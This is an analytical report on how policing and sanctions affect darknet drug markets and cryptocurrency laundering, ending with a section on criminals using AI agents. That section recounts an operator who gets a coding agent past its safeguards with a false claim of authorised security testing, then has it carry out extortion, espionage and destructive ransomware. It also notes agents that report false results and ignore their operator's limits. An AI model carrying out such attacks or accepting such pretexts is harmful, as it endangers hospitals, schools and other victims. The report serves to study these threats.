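The operator can also steal the escrow, which users call an exit scam. If a market sells $1 million worth of goods a week, charges 4% and holds two weeks' payments, its operator can steal $2 million, equal to 50 weeks of commission. An operator who expects the police to arrive within 50 weeks would make more by stealing the money now. Some markets use wallets that need two of three keys, held by the buyer, the seller and the market, so the operator can't take the money alone. By UNODC's count, darknet markets lasted 16 months on average between 2010 and 2023, and many ended because of exit scams, hacks or voluntary closures.

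### From Silk Road to Archetyp

| Market | Closed | What police obtained | Where many users went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | October 2013 | The founder and over $33 million in bitcoin | Black Market Reloaded, Sheep |
| Silk Road 2, Cloud 9 and a small market called Hydra | November 2014 | 17 arrests and over $1.3 million in assets across the operation | Agora, Evolution |
| AlphaBay | July 2017 | Servers and an alleged administrator | Hansa, Dream Market |
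| Hansa | July 2017 | Nearly four weeks of users' messages | Dream Market, though few did so openly |
| Hydra (a much larger Russian-language market) | April 2022 | Servers and about $25 million in bitcoin | Kraken, Mega, OMG, Blacksprut |
| Archetyp | June 2025 | Eight arrests and €7.8 million in frozen assets | Abacus, TorZon |

The FBI estimated that Silk Road sold about $200 million worth of goods in under three years. In the six weeks after it closed, the number of sellers doubled on one rival market, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep. A judge sentenced Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, to life in prison in 2015. AlphaBay grew far larger than Silk Road in the two years after the sentence, which is consistent with the weak evidence for severe punishment as a deterrent.

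### What happened after Operation Onymous

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied Operation Onymous, the police takedowns of November 2014. They followed three markets that police closed and two that stayed open, Agora and Evolution, for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks afterwards. They counted listings, sellers and customer reviews using copies of the markets' pages that an independent researcher had saved. They used reviews as a proxy for sales, since most buyers leave one. The copies were patchy, so they compared trends and ran no significance tests.

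Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police hadn't taken down. Sales then rose to about twice their level before the operation, and the number of active sellers had nearly returned to its peak by the end of the study. Prices barely changed, which fits poorly with the usual theory of drug enforcement, that sellers charge buyers more when the risk of arrest rises.

Many of the original sellers did not seem to be part of this recovery. Twelve weeks later, just 8% of those who had traded only on the closed markets were selling on Agora or Evolution under a recognisable name, compared with 81% of those who had sold only on the surviving markets. The other 92% of sellers from the closed markets may have quit, but they may also have changed their names, moved to a smaller market or gone back to selling in person.

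The study had no comparison group unaffected by the operation. Seller numbers had been growing for most of 2014, so a return to the old peak could still mean fewer sellers than there would have been without the operation. Sales doubled, so it is harder to argue that police reduced them.

Online drug markets lost more sellers after a fraud than after a police operation. In March 2015, the operators of the Evolution market disappeared with their customers' money. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked 39 markets from 2013 to 2015 and estimated statistically significant drops of 627 sellers after the police operation Onymous and 910 after Evolution closed. Evolution was the largest market by then, so its size may explain some of the difference.

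### When the police ran the market

*Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) describes the operations of summer 2017 as a shift in police strategy. Dutch police secretly took over Hansa in June, after its administrators were arrested in Germany. In early July the FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the Dutch police had switched off the encryption of private messages and were reading customers' postal addresses. After running Hansa for 27 days, the Dutch police closed it and announced the operation.

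*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined how sellers reacted by looking at Dream Market, which became the leading market that summer. Its forum had been gaining about 20 users a day, but from July it gained more than 60. The researchers looked up all 220 sellers who registered in July and August, using a search engine that matched usernames and encryption keys across markets. About 50% had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both. The other 40% had no traceable history. Sellers from AlphaBay started arriving as soon as it closed. When Hansa closed, the number of known Hansa sellers stopped growing, while sellers with no history kept appearing.

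Van Wegberg and Verburgh concluded that many sellers had abandoned their reputations because they feared the police could identify them. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Hansa was a small market, so few of its sellers would have appeared on the surviving market anyway, and some of the sellers there with no history must have been beginners. Most sellers from the markets closed by Onymous also disappeared, although that operation involved no such trick. The Onymous study followed sellers forward from the closed markets, while Van Wegberg and Verburgh worked backwards from the surviving one. Without knowing how many sellers Hansa had, nobody can tell whether an unusual share of them disappeared.

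Infiltration is still likely to do more damage than closure. A seller whose market closes can move to another and post a message signed with the same private key, so old customers will know it is the same person. But if police ran the old market, they may have linked that key to evidence of the seller's identity, such as a parcel or a careless message. The seller must then either risk arrest by using the key again or start over with no reviews. Infiltration also gives users a reason to suspect that police run any market that is still open.

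If Hansa did frighten sellers, the fear seems to have faded. Fares reports in *An archetypal drug market* that Archetyp encouraged new arrivals to post signed messages linking them to their old accounts. When police seized Archetyp in June 2025, its sellers were on forums within hours, proving who they were. Police may also be unable to repeat the Hansa operation often, because running a drug market means letting drug sales continue, which some countries' laws wouldn't allow.

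After police closed Archetyp, fraudsters launched a fake "Archetyp V2" and impersonated well-known sellers. So many users moved to Abacus that it suffered outages, and within weeks it vanished in an apparent exit scam. According to UNODC, Abacus had handled over 70% of bitcoin sales on Western darknet markets. Its operators may have expected the police to target the biggest remaining market next. If so, the Archetyp operation also led to the closure of Abacus, though that closure left customers' money with criminals.

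### Operation TorNado

Records from closed markets can also lead police to the people who used them. On November 12, 2026, the FBI announced the results of Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and involved 14 countries. Police arrested 354 people, 132 of them in the United States, and seized 5.7 tonnes of drugs, 209 firearms and more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*). The operation targeted people who had traded on five markets that were already offline: Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). Evidence from earlier seizures helped police identify these traders (Frank, 2026, *Darknet-Razzia*).

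| Operation | Announced | Arrests | Cash and cryptocurrency seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisrupTor | 2020 | Over 170 | Over $6.5 million |
| Dark HunTor | 2021 | 150 | Over $31 million |
| SpecTor | 2023 | 288 | $53.4 million |
| RapTor | 2025 | 270 | Over $200 million |
| TorNado | 2026 | 354 | Over $234 million |

The earlier totals come from the Department of Justice's *International Law Enforcement Operation Targeting Opioid Traffickers on the Darknet*, the DEA's *Department of Justice Announces Results of Operation Dark HunTor* (2021), a 2023 speech by Attorney General Merrick Garland and a 2025 statement from the immigration agency ICE. Arrests have roughly doubled since 2020, and the money seized has grown 36-fold. Some of that growth is due to the rise in bitcoin's price, but the weight of drugs seized also rose, from 850 kilograms in SpecTor to 5.7 tonnes in TorNado.

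Archetyp alone had about 3,200 registered sellers and 612,000 customer accounts, according to Cybersecurity Help's *One of longest-running drug marketplaces Archetyp Market shut down*. If all 354 people arrested had been Archetyp sellers, police would have caught 11% of its sellers in 18 months, or about 7% a year. The true share is probably well below that, because some were buyers and others had used different markets or none. However, many seller accounts are idle and some people have several, so police may have caught a larger share of active sellers than the account numbers suggest. The risk to buyers was tiny. Even if everyone arrested had been an Archetyp customer, that would be about one account in 1,700.

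A count of arrests could understate the effect on trade, because a small fraction of sellers make a large share of sales. The head of the FBI's darknet drug team told reporters the team was going after the "big fish", but the published totals don't show how much the arrested sellers had sold.

The amount of money seized is more impressive. At $2.5 billion a year, darknet markets would take in $3.75 billion over 18 months. The $234 million seized is about 6% of that, well above the 1.1% of criminal profits in general that Europol estimates is confiscated. The comparison is rough, because seizures aren't final confiscations, and some of the money was probably savings from earlier years or income from offline dealing. But the $2.5 billion includes Russian-language markets, which TorNado didn't target, so the seizures would be a larger share of the targeted markets' revenue.

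### Sales before and after

Chainalysis estimates that darknet market revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2022 to nearly $2.6 billion in 2025, according to MEXC's *Chainalysis Reports Highlights the Evolution of Illicit Activities in the Darknet Market*. TRM Labs, a competitor, estimates in its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* that the markets grew by 20% in 2025 alone. So sales were still rising during the first eight months of the TorNado operation. It ended in October 2026, too recently for annual estimates to show what happened afterward.

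These figures can't measure the effect of closing Archetyp, because it accepted only Monero, which such totals leave out. If its customers switched to a market that takes bitcoin, the takedown would look like an increase in trade. The effect would be small either way. Police put Archetyp's sales at at least €250 million over about five years, or around 2% of the worldwide total each year.

Of the darknet market takedowns, Hydra's is the most likely to have had a lasting effect. Chainalysis estimated worldwide darknet market revenue at about $3.1 billion in 2021, when Hydra dominated the trade. Revenue fell by roughly a third in 2022, the year German police seized Hydra's servers, and three years later it still hadn't fully recovered. The real fall may have been smaller, because analysts need time to identify the cryptocurrency addresses of new markets. The four biggest darknet markets in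 2025 all served mainly Russian speakers, so their growth is weak evidence about how well Germany or the United States can control small groups at home. The same is true of the long survival of Russian ransomware gangs.

Another measure of the trade is the number of listings. Drug Trends (2026), an Australian monitoring programme, found 30,501 drug listings on darknet markets in February 2025 and 52,185 in January 2026, a rise of 71% despite the loss of Archetyp in between. The trend wasn't statistically significant, and sellers often list the same goods on several markets. The count also seems to have missed most or all of Abacus. UNODC says Abacus had more than 40,000 products, but only Archetyp and another market, Drughub, ever passed 10,000 listings in the Australian data. With Abacus included, the total may well have fallen.

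### Messaging apps

UNODC thinks darknet sales levelled off or declined after 2020, while retail sales through social media kept growing and are now clearly larger. It also sees signs that orders over $1,000 make up more than half of darknet drug sales by value. Some of those buyers presumably resell the drugs, so darknet markets may supply the people who sell through apps.

Takedowns may have pushed some sellers onto apps, but apps are also easier to use than Tor, and a local dealer can deliver within the hour. Police would find it harder to shut down thousands of channels than one market, since a banned seller can open a new account in minutes. But buyers on apps usually lose the protection of escrow, and the company that runs an app can give police information about its users. Telegram started giving police the phone numbers and IP addresses of more suspects after France arrested its founder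 in 2024. TorNado also targeted an Oregon group accused of selling cocaine and other drugs through a Telegram channel and mailing them to customers.

Police may have more influence over what the markets sell than over how much they sell. Europol said Archetyp was one of the few darknet markets that allowed fentanyl (Kar-Gupta, Reuters). Most others probably banned it at least partly to avoid police attention. A policy brief from Swansea University (2021) recommended concentrating on the most harmful sellers and markets, which would give the rest a reason to avoid the most dangerous drugs.

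### Street dealing recovers too

Darknet markets handle a small part of the drug trade. The UN estimated worldwide retail drug sales at about $320 billion for 2003, more than a hundred times what darknet markets received in 2025. A record 331 million people used drugs in 2024, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026), and most of them probably never bought any on the darknet.

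Street crackdowns have much the same record as online ones. Most of the studies that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni reviewed found little or no effect on prices or on the number of users and sellers. A large police operation in Vancouver moved drug use into neighbouring areas without changing prices or how often people used drugs. Dealers elsewhere responded to crackdowns by leaving open street markets and selling by phone to people they knew. Darknet buyers similarly concentrated their purchases on fewer sellers after Onymous. However, a controlled experiment in Jersey City found no displacement.

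The trade can also survive a much higher risk of punishment than TorNado created. Peter Reuter and colleagues estimated that regular street dealers in Washington in the late 1980s had about a 22% chance of going to prison in any given year. That is about three times the 7% upper estimate for Archetyp sellers, even though it counts imprisonment and not just arrest. Washington's dealers ran unusual risks because they worked in the open at the height of the crack trade, and online sellers can also be arrested outside big international operations. Even so, selling online is probably safer than selling on a street corner was then. This probable drop in risk is better evidence that the state's enforcement advantage has eroded than the trade's survival is.

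Online sellers risk being identified from records of past sales, which street dealers mostly avoid. When police clear a street corner, they rarely learn who bought and sold there the year before. A seized market server may hold records on thousands of buyers and sellers, and police can keep using them for years after the market has closed.

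## Do financial sanctions still work when money moves on blockchains?

Governments use financial sanctions mostly against people and organisations they can't arrest, such as Russian bankers and North Korean hackers. A sanction makes it illegal to do business with the target, so it works only if other people refuse the target's money. For decades, it was mostly banks that refused it. Cryptocurrency lets people pay without a bank, and sanctioned groups used it far more in 2025 than in 2024.

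### How American sanctions reach foreigners

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of sanctioned people, companies and other targets. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, and American banks must block any money they hold for a listed person.

The list matters abroad because foreign banks make dollar payments through accounts they keep at American banks, known as correspondent accounts. If a Turkish importer pays a Vietnamese factory in dollars, the money usually moves between two such accounts in New York, where the banks check both names against the list. The Treasury can also threaten the foreign bank itself. A 2001 law, described in FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026), lets the Treasury declare a foreign institution a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid American banks to keep correspondent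 accounts for it. Losing access to dollars would cost most banks far more than losing one customer, so they often obey American sanctions that their own governments don't impose.

Two people can exchange dollar stablecoins without a bank in New York, so since 2018 OFAC has listed wallet addresses as well as names. The first addresses it listed belonged to two Iranians who had converted a ransomware gang's bitcoin into Iranian money. The owner of a listed address can still spend what is there, but everyone else can now see whose money it is. Exchanges add the address to their screening software and refuse deposits they can trace back to it, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze any of its tokens held there. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it. Its owner can also create a new address in seconds, so a listing is soon out of date unless somebody keeps tracing the coins.

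A listing can also implicate people who have done nothing wrong. After OFAC listed the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, somebody used it to send small sums to the public addresses of celebrities, who had no way to refuse them. OFAC said it wouldn't prioritize such cases.

### Tornado Cash

OFAC had already sanctioned one mixer, Blender, whose operators held customers' coins. Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts that hold the coins instead. A user deposits a fixed amount, say 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves mathematically that they hold the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which, and the contract pays 100 ether to a new address. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the contracts.

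According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the Treasury said criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. But $7 billion was nearly all the money that had ever passed through the mixer, including money from people who simply wanted privacy. The tracing company Elliptic linked about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. A district court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but an appeals court reversed the decision in November 2024. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that owning something includes being able to keep others from using it, and nobody, not even the developers, could keep anyone from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. They concluded that the contracts weren't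 property and that the Treasury had no power to block them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

The ruling protects only contracts that nobody can change. An American who knowingly helps North Korea launder money still breaks the law, whatever software they use. Congress could also extend sanctions law to cover the contracts the ruling protects.

Governments could act against the developers more easily than against the code. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the listing, and in 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges that he had conspired to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026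 prosecutors sought a second trial on the other two charges. A third developer, a Russian, was still at large when Storm stood trial.

### What the listing did to Tornado Cash

Use of the mixer fell as soon as OFAC listed it, even though the contracts worked as before. Daily deposits dropped by about 83%, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper with data up to the end of 2023, found that average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 before the listing to 307 after it. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found declines of more than 90% within a month on three blockchains, though it started from a much higher estimate of earlier use. Its data run to June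 2025 and show no recovery in the three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

Most people had reached the mixer through websites and popular wallets. The main websites went offline, wallet companies blocked the mixer or displayed warnings, and some exchanges refused coins from it. Websites, wallet companies and exchanges are all intermediaries of the kind Goldsmith and Wu wrote about.

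Law-abiding users probably had the most reason to leave the mixer. A thief who already risks a long prison sentence has little more to fear from breaking sanctions. In the first eight weeks of sanctions, 487 addresses still deposited about 47,000 ether, then worth $62.6 million, or an average of nearly $130,000 per address. But losing honest users also hurts thieves, because a mixer needs many users to hide any one of them.

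Researchers disagree about how much the crowd shrank. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the listing, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools refilled after an initial rush of withdrawals, and that all but the largest came to hold more than their average before the listing. Cristodaro and colleagues' own deposit and withdrawal counts fit the second account better. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the Ethereum pools in June 2025, far more than the third or less that their account implies. Almost 1,300 deposits of 100 ether had not yet been withdrawn, so somebody withdrawing 100 ether could still hide among nearly that many possible owners. But with few new deposits each week, a large withdrawal is easier to match to its deposit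 if the two are only days apart.

The companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks, known as builders, could have shut the mixer down by leaving out its transactions. In the New York Fed study, just 12 builders assembled about 79% of blocks. Some refused Tornado Cash transactions, but others accepted them, and an earlier study found delays of only seconds. After the district court sided with the Treasury in 2023, several large builders began refusing too, and two builders assembled more than half of the blocks that still included the mixer's transactions. Those blocks tended to pay lower fees, so the two weren't including the transactions for profit. A state might be able to restrict the mixer by targeting those two builders, but it would have to stop new ones from taking their place.

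None of these studies could trace where former users went. The ransomware gangs that gave up mixers mostly moved their money between blockchains instead, so a fall in mixing doesn't mean an equal fall in laundering.

### Garantex, Grinex and A7A5

Garantex was a Moscow exchange where customers could swap roubles for cryptocurrency. OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022, citing more than $100 million of transactions with criminals, including nearly $6 million from the ransomware gang Conti. It stayed open for almost three more years. American prosecutors say Garantex moved its funds to new addresses every day so that other exchanges' software wouldn't recognise them.

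In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's websites and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million. Indian police then arrested one of the exchange's administrators, who was on holiday there. Garantex closed, but a new exchange called Grinex soon offered Garantex's customers their lost balances in A7A5, a stablecoin worth one rouble.

The token A7A5 comes from A7, a payment network that the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor launched in 2024 with the help of Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions. A Russian importer can buy A7A5 with roubles, swap it for the dollar stablecoin USDT and pay a supplier abroad. RUSI's *Episode 4*, a podcast from a British defence think tank, describes the token as a bridge from roubles to USDT. Tether might freeze the importer's USDT, but the issuer of A7A5 won't freeze tokens at Washington's request. An importer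 who holds A7A5 until it's time to pay therefore risks a freeze only during the swap and the payment.

Chainalysis counted $93.3 billion of A7A5 transactions in 2025. Only about $500 million worth of the tokens existed, so the average token changed hands nearly 190 times. Russia's foreign trade in goods comes to around $700 billion a year. Even if every A7A5 transaction had paid for goods, they would have covered about 13% of that trade. Much of the turnover was probably people trading A7A5 for other tokens.

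The United States imposed sanctions on Grinex, A7 and the A7A5 token in August 2025. Their effect is hard to judge because the figures conflict. 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, said in July 2026 that A7A5 trading had collapsed by 96%. But FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion of transactions from February 2025 to June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026). Subtracting Chainalysis's figure for 2025 leaves about $86 billion for the first half of 2026, a faster pace than in 2025. Both reports could be right if the collapse came late in that period, or if the token stopped trading on exchanges while A7 and its clients kept transferring it among themselves. Promsvyazbank's chairman gives a lower total of nearly $140 billion.

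On October 1, 2026 the Treasury also listed A7 as a significant transnational criminal organisation, saying that Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard had used it. Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7* (2026) describes A7 as hundreds of companies outside Russia that process payments for clients there. *Treasury Targets A7 Network Shadow Banking Ring Used by Iran* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposed banning American financial institutions from making transfers that involve these companies. The proposal treats A7 largely as a banking problem, and many suppliers do still want money in a bank account, however good A7's token is.

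### North Korea's thefts

Sanctions have kept North Korea out of most of the world's banks for years, which is one reason it steals cryptocurrency. Its hackers took about $2 billion of the more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Fortune (2025). Almost $1.5 billion of North Korea's total came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit. Two months later, less than 4% of the Bybit money was frozen.

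On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) traced it to North Korea. The response was much faster than for Bybit. Freezes began within an hour of the first withdrawals, and about $2.8 billion (44%) was frozen by the time Chainalysis published the next day. Some of the Binance money was in stablecoins, which their issuers could freeze, while Bybit had lost mostly ether, which has no issuer.

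That still left the thieves with about $3.6 billion, two and a half times what they took from Bybit. South Korea's central bank estimates North Korea's annual output at less than $30 billion. If the hackers can spend even half of what they kept, that will be worth more than 6% of a year's output.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts at $7.4 billion for 2026 and $12.8 billion since 2017. Chainalysis attributes nearly 89% of reported hacking losses in 2026 up to October 29 to North Korea, up from 15% in 2021. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that Chainalysis didn't say whether its figure includes Binance. It almost certainly does, because Chainalysis's total for North Korea since 2021, $13.2 billion, is slightly more than TRM's total since 2017, which includes Binance.

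Thefts by everyone other than North Korea are better evidence about small groups. They totaled about $1.4 billion in 2025. If the $7.4 billion is 89% of the losses in 2026, everyone else stole about $0.9 billion in the first ten months, a slightly slower pace. The two companies may count differently, and North Korea may have committed some of the unattributed thefts. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that private thieves are taking more than before.

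### Who received the $154 billion?

Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) estimates that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. Sanctioned entities received roughly $104 billion of that, 694% more than the year before, according to AMBCrypto, which implies about $13 billion in 2024. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives a revised 2024 total of $57.2 billion, which leaves about $44 billion for other illicit addresses that year.

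| Received by illicit addresses | 2024, revised | 2025, first estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned entities | About $13 billion | About $104 billion | $91 billion |
| Everyone else | About $44 billion | About $50 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $57 billion | $154 billion | $97 billion |

Sanctioned entities therefore account for about 94% of the growth. A7A5's $93.3 billion equals 61% of the 2025 total and 90% of the amount sanctioned entities received. Chainalysis may not have counted every A7A5 transaction as illicit, particularly those from before the United States listed the token. But it probably counted most of them, because otherwise the other sanctioned entities would have had to receive several times as much as in 2024.

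The 13% increase for everyone else is probably too small, because Chainalysis has revised its 2024 figures upward but not yet its 2025 figures. It raised its 2024 total by 40%, from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. If the $50 billion for 2025 also rises by 40%, it will reach $70 billion, 59% more than in 2024. Sanctioned entities would still account for more than three-quarters of the total growth.

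Most of the growth thus came from a payment network that a Russian state bank helped build, and from its clients. An importer who pays in A7A5 breaks American law with the approval of the Russian government, which can still tax or imprison him. The $154 billion is good evidence that the United States has trouble enforcing its rules inside Russia. It is much weaker evidence on whether a fraud ring in Ohio can evade American law enforcement, or one in Moscow can evade Russia's. The $50 billion is more relevant to small groups, although it also includes what North Korea stole.

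### Laundering for hire

Small groups may still benefit from what states and their clients build, because they can hire the same launderers. A gang of ten that can't set up hundreds of shell companies can pay somebody who has. FinCEN found that Huione Group, the Cambodian conglomerate that launched its own stablecoin after a freeze, laundered money for both North Korean hackers and Southeast Asian fraud gangs. Garantex served ransomware gangs as well as ordinary Russian customers.

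Huione also ran a marketplace, Haowang Guarantee, where launderers advertised their services. The marketplace held deposits from both sides so that a fraudster could trust a launderer he had never met, much as darknet markets hold a buyer's payment. Chainalysis knew about only part of this business at first. It later raised its estimate for 2023, and *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* attributes much of the increase to organisations such as the sellers on Huione.

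Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion in laundering that Chainalysis identified, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The networks used nearly 1,800 wallets, which handled an average of about $9 million each.

These networks have an unusual advantage because many otherwise law-abiding people want what they sell. China generally lets its citizens exchange only $50,000 worth of yuan a year for foreign currency. Suppose a family in Shanghai wants $300,000 for a flat in Vancouver, and a gang in Canada has $300,000 in cash from selling drugs. The family pays yuan into the launderer's account in China, and the launderer gives the family the gang's dollars in Canada. The gang receives yuan or stablecoins, and no money crosses a border through a bank. Since the family also pays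 for the service, the launderer can charge the gang less. Such families are escaping their own government's rules, but people used underground bankers to get money out of China long before cryptocurrency.

Enforcement has hurt Huione without clearly ending its business. Its payment company lost its Cambodian licence in March 2025. In May FinCEN proposed cutting the group off from American banks, and the messaging service Telegram closed its channels. FinCEN's ban became final in October. By November a company called H-Pay had put up its signs at Huione Pay's headquarters, and callers to a Huione hotline were told to use H-Pay's app. One compound where fraud gangs worked required everyone inside to use H-Pay for payments. Then so many customers tried to withdraw their money that H-Pay couldn't pay them all, and a notice on its door in December offered a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". In June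 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and any other successor, so that it wouldn't need a new rule each time the business changed its name.

Those depositors show a weakness of renting. A gang that hires a launderer depends on a helper again, and the helper may fail, steal the money or keep records that police later seize. Sharing a launderer with North Korea adds to the risk, because the US government puts much more effort into closing such a business than it would into closing one that served only a few fraudsters.

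States have also chosen not to use some of their powers. In November 2026 FinCEN dropped a six-year-old plan to extend the collection of identifying details to much smaller cross-border payments and to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A small group's money is most likely to move in smaller payments, but the plan would also have exposed the payments of a great many innocent people.

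Sanctions can still deter a small group that they never name, by making laundering more expensive. Suppose a group expects a fraud to bring in $200,000, with costs and an expected penalty totaling $160,000 before laundering. If a launderer charges 10%, the group keeps $180,000, for an expected profit of $20,000. At 25%, it keeps $150,000, for an expected loss of $10,000. Launderers' fees are therefore a better guide than the $154 billion to whether services built for states are helping small groups. If fees fall while governments keep shutting launderers down, enforcement is becoming less effective.

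## How have AI agents changed crime so far?

Offenders who hire launderers, hackers or translators depend on people who may cheat them or talk to the police. Since 2025 some offenders have given part of this work to AI agents instead, and one person has been able to attack dozens or hundreds of organisations within weeks. There is much less evidence that offenders earn more as a result.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that found criminals among their users, and from security companies that sell protection against them. Both kinds of company have reason to publish the most striking cases. They can often see what an agent did, but they seldom know whether anybody paid.

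### Extortion with a coding agent

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and threaten to publish it. The victims included hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The agent looked for weak points, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in bitcoin.

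The criminal wrote the agent a file of standing instructions, which falsely claimed that the attacks were authorised security testing, and kept directing it during the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might once have taken a team (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*).

Anthropic didn't report any payments. If one victim in five had paid, roughly the rate in Coveware's recent cases, the three payments would have totaled between $225,000 and $1.5 million. That would be a lot for one person to make in a month, but the true figure may be zero.

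A few months later Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each switch from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to keep. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. People also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

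This campaign shows how little human labour such an operation needs, but it isn't evidence that small groups can escape states, because a government ran it. The campaign relied mostly on free tools that anybody can download, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found that lone criminals had since adopted the same way of working.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an AI agent carried out most of a ransomware attack. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, calls it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware" and names the operator JadePuffer. The agent broke into one system, searched it for passwords and then attacked a company's database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, wiped whole databases and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds.

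The agent carried out the break-in, but Clark later clarified that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The agent also had a password for the database server that it hadn't found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier.

The victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying, because the agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The agent's code also contained a claim that the deleted databases had been copied to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

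Clark couldn't tell whether the operator even controlled the payment address. It appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the agent may have reproduced it from its training data, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. If the operator didn't control it, a victim who paid would have sent the money to someone else. Aaron Walton, an analyst at another security company, thought the operator looked distinctly unskilled, according to Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026).

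Established gangs unlock sample files to convince doubtful victims, but JadePuffer couldn't have done this without the key. A more careful operator could easily avoid this mistake. Sysdig has since reported that JadePuffer deployed ransomware built to destroy AI models.

### 395 organisations in 48 countries

The largest documented campaign began on August 31, 2026. An attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used hundreds of AI agents to break into organisations that ran PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents used software from OpenAI and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, identified 395 victims in 48 countries. The attacker started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim in under four hours. Once the full campaign started, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations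 in 26 seconds.

The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3%. They might have taken over more if the attacker had been quicker to follow up some of the break-ins. They took over an American high school's network in seven minutes.

GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, deploy ransomware or sell the access. At the average price of $439 that brokers were getting in early 2026, access to all 395 installations would have sold for about $173,000. Access to most of them was probably worth less, since nearly half were in education and selling so many at once would push the price down. Extortion could bring in more but would take more work.

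The attacker had also given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and most of the former Soviet Union, but the agents attacked some of those countries anyway. GreyNoise's country totals include 20 installations in listed countries, including China and Kazakhstan, but none in Russia. Russian gangs depend on official tolerance, and they could lose it if their agents ignored such a list.

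### What other offenders use AI for

Affiliates of the data-theft gang ShinyHunters have used agents with more success. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic found that agents did nearly all of this work. Affiliates also stole victims' access keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing.

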